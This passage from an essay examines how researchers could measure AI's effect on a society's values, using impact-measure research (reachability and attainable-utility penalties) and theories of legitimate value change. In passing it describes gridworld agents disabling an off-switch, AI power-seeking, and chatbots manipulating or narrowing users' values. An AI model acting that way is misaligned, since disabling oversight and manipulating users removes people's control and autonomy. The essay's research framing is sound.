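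Short experiments can do better at keeping the control group from using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), only 1% of the students who had to learn without AI used it. But nobody can supervise a control group for ten years, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, says that evaluators usually can't anticipate every form of contamination. Neither experiment measured opinions, but AI use in the control group would also affect one that did.

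Indirect exposure is harder to detect because it can reach people in the control group who have followed the rules. They may read a friend's AI-assisted post or hear a colleague repeat a chatbot's argument. Röttger and colleagues note that people already use AI to write news articles and speeches for national legislatures.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this affects a result. Suppose that in year 10 a researcher in the imaginary country compares the AI's users with people who have never used it. The true effect of AI on support for the norm is 10 points, but 60% of the control group are exposed indirectly, and this shifts them half as far as using the AI would. The control group's support has therefore risen by

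0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 points

and the experiment finds a difference of 7. In general,

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share exposed × strength of exposure)

In the earlier example, one person lived without AI among people who used it, and 10 points shrank to 5. This corresponds to a whole control group being exposed at half strength.

| Share of the control group exposed at half strength | Measured effect when the true effect is 10 points |
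|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 30% | 8.5 |
| 60% | 7 |
| 90% | 5.5 |

If researchers repeated the experiment every few years, they would see the effect shrink from 10 points towards 5.5 as the AI's influence spread to almost everyone. They might wrongly conclude that people were learning to resist that influence.

A researcher who knew both the share exposed and the strength of exposure could correct the result by dividing 7 by 0.7. But the strength is hard to measure. With 60% exposed, a measured effect of 7 points would imply a true effect of 8.2 if indirect exposure worked at a quarter of full strength, and 12.7 if it worked at three quarters. Contamination can also make an estimate too high. If exposed non-users reacted against what users told them and moved half as far as users in the opposite direction, the control group's support would fall by 3 points and the measured effect would be 13.

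Changed institutions are a bigger problem because they affect both groups equally. If 4 of the 10 points came about because employers began to publish their pay scales and everyone got used to it, both groups would shift by those 4 points, and the experiment could detect at most 6. Asking the control group how often they talked to AI users would not reveal the other 4.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contamination, spillover and mid-study model updates among the threats to such experiments. It recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way influence spreads. If pupils influence their classmates, researchers can assign whole classes instead of individuals. For a society's values, the right unit might be a town or even a country, but people in different towns still read the same news. If everyone has an assistant, as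 Tomašev and colleagues assume in their simulation, nobody is left for a control group.

### Taking AI away from its users

If researchers can't find people who live without AI, they can ask users to stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants on two schedules: two weeks for 306 participants and only one day for the other 319.

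Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for two weeks, and these participants also reported more frequent in-person contact. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. The study didn't measure moral or political attitudes, but it may still be relevant to them, since people who ask one another for help also hear one another's views.

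A withdrawal experiment uses an inaction baseline that begins on the day of the withdrawal. It shows what happens when a person who already relies on AI stops using it while everyone around them carries on as before. Losing a tool that people depend on is also a shock in itself. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study in which South Korean knowledge workers tried to go four days without language models. The researchers expected that this might cause stress and told participants they could quit at any time. They recruited 11 people and excluded one who did not follow the protocol.

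The results of Zhao and colleagues also suggest that stopping AI use is different from never having started. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, those who had stopped for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Years of AI use may likewise have effects that persist through a two-week break. The reduction in loneliness was also larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though not for those who used it more each day. The researchers suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines.

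Opinions may be even harder to reverse than routines. Someone in the imaginary country who came to support published pay after an AI found them the research will not forget that research when they lose the AI. If all 10 points came about this way, a two-week withdrawal would show no effect, because it can detect only the influence that depends on continued use.

### Data that only early surveys can provide

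Researchers can still test what a new instruction does to a chatbot's users, compare one model with another, and follow people for months after a conversation. They can also record how much contact a control group has with AI, so that others can correct the results once they know more about indirect exposure. In places where few people use AI, or for kinds of AI that have hardly spread, they can still survey people before it spreads.

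Researchers can't go back and ask people what they thought before AI became common. Long-running social surveys recorded answers to some questions, but there is no starting-state baseline for questions nobody asked in time. Asking people to remember doesn't solve this, because they may unknowingly adjust their memories to fit their present views.

Even a carefully planned study can lose data in this way. Velez and colleagues planned to survey their participants again four weeks after the experiment, but dropped the plan because the effect of the hidden persuasion was so small. They therefore can't say how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted. A survey next year could show how much of that effect remained by then, but not how much remained after four weeks.

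For a whole society, the most valuable missing data may be the trend in opinion before the release. If the imaginary country's first survey is in year 0, researchers have no earlier trend to subtract from the later rise in support. Surveys from the five years before the release would have shown that trend, but researchers can't go back and run them in year 10.

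## Why distance from a baseline is not the same as harm

Suppose researchers in the imaginary country had surveys from well before the release and a control group that AI had never reached, even indirectly. They could then report with confidence that AI had raised support for the norm by 10 percentage points, but they still wouldn't know whether that change was bad.

A baseline helps us work out how much of a change the AI caused. Deciding whether the change is welcome is a separate task. Krakovna drew this distinction when she told a reader of her post that a baseline shows only what happens by default. The reader replied that a default in which somebody dies feels different from one in which nobody does. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't consider such judgements. If nobody deploys an agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Turner also asked, "how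 do you know what should happen?"

If a judgement about good and bad enters the penalty at all, it has to come in through the deviation measure.

### One vase or a hundred

The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, depends on how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state:

1 − R(actual state; baseline state)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. If the quickest route from x to y takes N steps, R(x; y) is γ to the power N. It is 1 when the agent is already at y and 0 when the agent can never reach y.

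A single irreversible act pushes this penalty to its maximum of 1. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the agent therefore receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

That is why agents using unreachability pushed the box into the corner in the experiment mentioned earlier. The careful route pushes the box to the right. The agent could push it back from there, but would then be standing on the wrong side of it, so this route also makes the exact original board unreachable. Since the penalty is 1 either way and each move loses the agent 1 point, it takes the corner route, which is slightly shorter. It did so with all three baselines, so a better baseline would not have helped.

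Two other measures led the agent to spare the box with every baseline. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state s from the baseline and from the actual state, and averages the losses:

(1 / number of states) · Σ max(R(baseline state; s) − R(actual state; s), 0)

A box in the corner rules out every board on which the box is somewhere else, while a box pushed to the right rules out far fewer. Attainable utility uses a set of rewards in place of the states:

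(1 / number of rewards) · Σ |V(baseline state) − V(actual state)|

V is the most the agent could go on to earn from one of those rewards.

A hypothetical room with three vases shows how the measures differ. The agent can break vases but not mend them, and there is no discounting. Each state is a combination of whole and broken vases, so there are eight states. Attainable utility is measured with three rewards, one for each vase, worth 1 point if that vase is whole at the end.

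| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Breaking the first vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, the second two more, and the third only one, so relative reachability rises by less with each vase. With a hundred vases in the room, breaking one would score 0.5 and breaking all of them just under 1, which is less than twice as bad. Attainable utility is proportional to the damage here only because the invented rewards happen to be about vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring in people's judgement of what matters.

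### Counting losses or counting all change

As written above, relative reachability counts only losses and attainable utility counts gains too, but researchers can use either rule with either measure.

On the off-switch board, with the inaction baseline, agents using a version of either measure that ignored gains disabled the switch, while agents whose measure counted all change left it alone. When the baseline was the starting state, agents left the switch alone under every version, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

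Counting all change means penalising improvements too. An agent that repairs a bridge makes new places reachable, and the measure penalises the repair as it would a demolition. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting gains can hinder desirable change more than counting losses does.

Which drawback is worse depends on what the penalty is for. In the comments under Vika's post, Turner separates two purposes: stopping a very capable AI from seizing power, and protecting things such as vases and cats. Penalizing gains in what the agent can do serves the first purpose, because power is such a gain. For the second, Turner points out that a measure based on the agent's own options would miss a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, because those options would hardly change. A measure applied to a society would have to be based on what people can do, not on what the AI can do.

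### Less waste, more poison

A measure can capture the size of a change accurately and still favour the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for output and penalised for releasing more waste, by mass, than an idle plant would. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen and others produce poison, so the penalty can favour a small amount of poison over a larger amount of oxygen.

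Suppose, using invented numbers, that two reactions each earn an AI 10 points an hour, minus a penalty of β points for each tonne of by-product. One leaves 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other leaves 5 tonnes of oxygen. The toxic reaction earns 10 − 2β and the harmless one 10 − 5β, so the toxic reaction scores higher at any β above zero. Once β is above 5, the AI does best by shutting the plant down. Lindner and colleagues add that if the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

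Distance from a baseline can also be a poor measure of harm when the change is in people's values. Suppose one assistant persuades 10% of adults that employers should publish what they pay, and another persuades 2% that some minority deserves no protection from the law. If distance from the no-AI world is the share of adults persuaded, the first assistant's effect counts as five times worse, even though the second's is more harmful.

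Lindner and colleagues discuss fixing this by building values into the deviation measure, so that poison counts for more than oxygen. They say how to specify those values is still an open problem. Koen Holtman, another commenter on the post, asked whether tuning a few constants could capture how people weigh a human life against the lives of pigeons or cats. Krakovna wanted to use as little information about values as possible, but agreed that using none was unlikely to work.

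### Has anyone arranged a society's values?

The case for penalising change without judging it rests on the idea from Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Holtman made the related point in the comments that a measure of closeness to the existing world contains a huge amount of information about what people want, provided that world is the real one and not a toy environment. The penalty's standard of what is good therefore comes from the people who arranged the world.

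The same may be true of a society's values. Norms about keeping promises or caring for the old have been tested for a long time, and a random change to them would probably do damage. But people have lived for centuries with norms that almost everyone now rejects. In 1800 no country let women vote in national elections, and slavery was legal in the British, Spanish and Portuguese colonies. A system that lost points for any departure from the values of 1800 would have had reason to resist abolition and women's suffrage. With an inaction baseline, it would have had no reason to resist them, but it would have lost points for bringing either forward by even a year.

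People's present approval of such changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because they grew up after the changes. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, retells a case from the historian Robert Baker. In nineteenth-century England, the wish to protect the dead from desecration clashed with the needs of medical schools, and an illegal trade in corpses developed. The Anatomy Acts resolved the conflict, and afterwards people treated the dead as if "responding to a different world". Someone from before the Acts might well have been appalled at how comfortable people later became with dissection.

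The assumption is still unjustified even if hindsight is unreliable. If the moral changes since 1800 were improvements, the values of 1800 were badly arranged. If they were a decline, today's values, which are the starting state for AI, are badly arranged. Either way, a society's holding certain values at a certain date is poor evidence that those values are good.

### The same ten points, scored three ways

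People who agree to measure only distance still have to choose how to measure it. The example below is an analogy with the deviation measures, and its numbers are invented.

The yes-or-no question about published pay covers four positions: employers should keep pay secret, may publish it, must publish it if they are large, or must all publish it. People who hold either of the last two count as supporters of the norm. In year 10 of the no-AI world, a quarter of adults hold each position, and anyone curious about a position can find a fair account of it. Three different AI systems could each raise support from 50% to 60%.

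| | No AI | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pay secret | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| May publish | 25% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Large employers must | 25% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| All employers must | 25% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| **Change in support** | – | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Loss of diversity** | – | 1 point | 18 points | 1 point |
| **Loss of reachable positions** | – | 0 | 0 | 15 points |

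Diversity here is the chance that two randomly chosen adults hold different positions. It is 75% without AI and 57% with System B, which draws people towards the middle. Reachability is the share of adults who could find a fair account of a position if they wanted one, averaged over the four positions. Systems A and B explain all four. System C gives only weak versions of the case for secrecy, and people rely on it so much that just 40% of adults could still find a fair account of it. That share falls by 60 points for this position, which lowers reachability by 15 points.

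The three systems change support by the same amount, but B is by far the worst for diversity, and only C affects reachability. Opinion surveys would give identical results for A and C, so a researcher would have to test what people are able to find out to tell the two systems apart.

Neither of the last two scores measures harm. Language models do seem to push people towards uniformity. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites growing evidence that the models' outputs are alike and that they draw human language towards their own patterns. But people using System B may have heard all four cases and settled on a sensible compromise. Nickel reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats the persistence of serious moral disagreement as a lack of progress. If the people who disagreed with B's majority could accept the result in a fair discussion, Kitcher might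 count the 18-point drop as progress.

Reachability has a similar problem. A measure that weights all positions equally records a loss if hardly anyone in a country could still come to favour slavery. It can also miss real losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that their measure accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for what the agent loses on the way. Similarly, a position may be easy to look up even if someone would lose their job for holding it.

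### Judges who have changed

In a gridworld, someone outside the experiment can settle whether a change was harmful, because the designer's performance function is fixed and breaking a vase doesn't alter the designer's opinion of vases. But when AI changes a society's values, it also changes the standards people will use to judge the result.

An opinion poll would therefore have the same weakness as the referendum described earlier. Suppose that in year 10 supporters of the norm say opinion on pay has moved in the right direction, and opponents say it hasn't. Approval of the shift would then be 60% if AI had added 10 points of support, and 90% if it had added 40. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to markets. Where an AI can reshape what people want, their purchases and clicks don't by themselves show that they are better off. The stronger the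 AI's influence, the more considered endorsement, independent measures of wellbeing, and chances to contest and reverse what happened the paper would require.

People from the no-AI world would not be neutral judges either, because their values would also have been shaped by influences such as their parents, their newspapers or the last recession. In a 2025 paper on authenticity, the philosopher S. A. Mortimer raises the general worry that people shape themselves by preferences and values they owe to the arbitrary circumstances of their birth and upbringing, so the self may be arbitrary "all the way down". Each of Carroll and colleagues' eight notions of alignment relies on a choice of judge, and each has problems.

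### Judging how the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging the process of value change instead of its outcome. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person was unable to determine the change and correct its course, or was much less able to do so than they should have been.

Two people in the imaginary country both come to support published pay. One asked an assistant about it, read the research and could have dropped the subject at any point. The other confides in a companion chatbot whose replies turn cold whenever they disagree with it. The two changes contribute equally to the 10 points, but only the second fails Ammann's test.

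Such a failure can happen without anyone intending it. Ammann describes an assistant scored on how well it predicts what its user wants to eat. It can improve its score by narrowing the user's tastes until the user always asks for a burger and fries. The user loses an interest in unfamiliar food without deciding to give it up.

The test also covers changes that an AI prevents. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop summary of Ammann's argument, says AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that kept support for the norm at 40% by playing down the arguments for the norm would fail the test, even though a comparison with the starting state would show no change.

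A process can be objectionable even when it changes nothing. Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion and found an effect on opinions too small to distinguish from zero. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to persuade customers in the same way, it would have almost no measurable influence, but most of those customers would still have good reason to be angry.

Sharma and colleagues turned a test of this kind into rules for the classifier that read Claude conversations. Signs of distorted values include a user who later says the AI talked them into a moral position, or who adopts its moral framing wholesale and then rejects it. Regret counts only if the user connects it with something the AI said or did. This requirement excludes people who changed their minds because of a therapist or a friend, but also everyone who never noticed what the AI had done.

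Under a strict reading of Ammann's criterion, much of ordinary life would be objectionable. Children don't determine their first values, and adults pick up many of theirs from colleagues and neighbours without thinking. The criterion works best on extreme cases, but AI influence will often fall between the extremes.

### Can a value be inauthentic if nobody manipulated anyone?

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) focus on changes in values that people don't notice. They look at how a person's values arose. Older theories of authenticity ask whether the person wholeheartedly endorses the values they act on, but people may endorse values supplied by an AI just as wholeheartedly. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a person must in principle be able to become aware of the shift. Otherwise the person can't judge whether it fits their "practical identity",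 the central commitments that shape how they see the world and act.

Two experiments support the concern. In one, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In the other, the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion, and only 30% when it opposed it. Neither experiment shows a lasting change in anyone's central commitments. The first tested a single unaided task, and the second concerned opinions about social media. Buijsman and colleagues say they are postulating the step from such results to inauthentic values.

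If they are right, the damage would be hard to repair. People can sometimes recover a lost skill by working without the AI, but a changed value is harder to detect, and the person who holds it may resist giving it up.

The philosopher Ron Aboodi replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support?* (2025). In *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez summarise his case as two objections: that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but are not a separate problem, and that worrying about authenticity and autonomy is specific to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

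The medical images seem to count against the first objection, because people absorbed a bias without anyone trying to persuade them of it. How much they count depends on how manipulation is defined. Some philosophers say it must be intended, while others include influence by someone who doesn't care whether it bypasses people's reasons. On the looser definition, a company that releases a biased system without checking it might be manipulating people, which would leave less to disagree about. In earlier work with Shlomo Cohen, Aboodi argued that many manipulations are wrong because they disrespect a person's "deliberative project", the continuing effort to run one's life by chosen ideals, plans and goals, an idea fairly close to that of a practical identity.

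The second objection is that one of Buijsman and colleagues' own arguments counts against them. They warned that people outside the West are especially at risk because language models lean towards American values. If Aboodi is right, a regulator who tested AI everywhere for authenticity would itself be spreading a Western value. Still, a community that values tradition over self-determination also has reason to object when a foreign chatbot erodes its traditions, though it would describe the loss differently.

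### Values that had no earlier version

These tests all concern a person who goes from holding one value to holding another. Nickel calls the social version the Simple Change Model, in which most of a society replaces an old set of values with a new one. Nickel argues that technology often affects values in other ways.

In emergent change, people form values for a situation that didn't exist before. Nickel's example is a teenager in 1990s California who discovers the early internet and comes to care about open access and playful anonymity. The teenager had no earlier view on the subject for these values to replace. In differential change, groups move in different directions. The birth control pill is a standard example of a technology that brought sexual freedom, but Nickel points out that for many Black Americans, birth-limiting technologies also included forced sterilisation and helped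 to stigmatise Black parenthood.

Emergent values are hard to judge with either baselines or process tests. Suppose people in year 10 disagree about whether it is rude to send a friend a condolence letter that an assistant wrote. Nobody in the no-AI world has a view on this, so there is no baseline figure to subtract. Someone who grew up with assistants also has no earlier practical identity to check the new value against.

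Ammann's question of whether people determined the change themselves is also hard to answer for the pill, because the answer differs between individual users and their society. Many women who took the pill made a free and informed decision about contraception, but none of them decided that their society's sexual norms should change.

### What a process test compares

A process test can work without some of the information a baseline requires. For example, an auditor who finds a chatbot lying to its users doesn't need to know how opinion would have developed by year 10 without the chatbot.

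But the tests still involve comparisons. Sharma and colleagues' classifier has to determine whether the AI caused the regret, which is the attribution problem again, within a single conversation. Buijsman and colleagues describe manipulated people as acting differently from how they otherwise would have. Ammann writes about platforms reducing people's ability to change course, and a reduction has to be measured against some baseline.

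One of the researchers who proposed the "natural preference shifts" baseline suggests, in a comment under Ammann's essay, that legitimacy could depend on what a person would have valued without the AI. The commenter concedes that this standard might block legitimate and beneficial changes because they wouldn't have happened without the AI, but argues that it would at least limit how bad the AI's effect could be.

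Process tests on individuals also miss harms that appear only across a whole population. In the childcare example, each parent asked for advice, received it honestly and could have ignored it, yet three of the four approaches to bringing up children nearly vanished. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz warns that personal AI advisers may stabilise domination by turning structural injustices into challenges for individuals to overcome. An underpaid worker might get excellent coaching in negotiation and never hear that the pay system is unfair. Queloz wants the norms behind such advisers to be open to public challenge. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* similarly argues that any consequential decision should be open to challenge, even if an AI could predict its effects perfectly.

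A process test needs a reference that mostly describes people's abilities rather than their opinions: whether they can notice an influence, find the other side of an argument and change their minds again. Like relative reachability, the test counts only losses, but it measures what people can do instead of what the agent can reach. These abilities are also easier to study than a world without AI. To examine System C, a researcher could give adults an hour to find the best case for keeping pay secret, half of them using the assistant and half working with a librarian. Defenders of pay secrecy would then grade the results.
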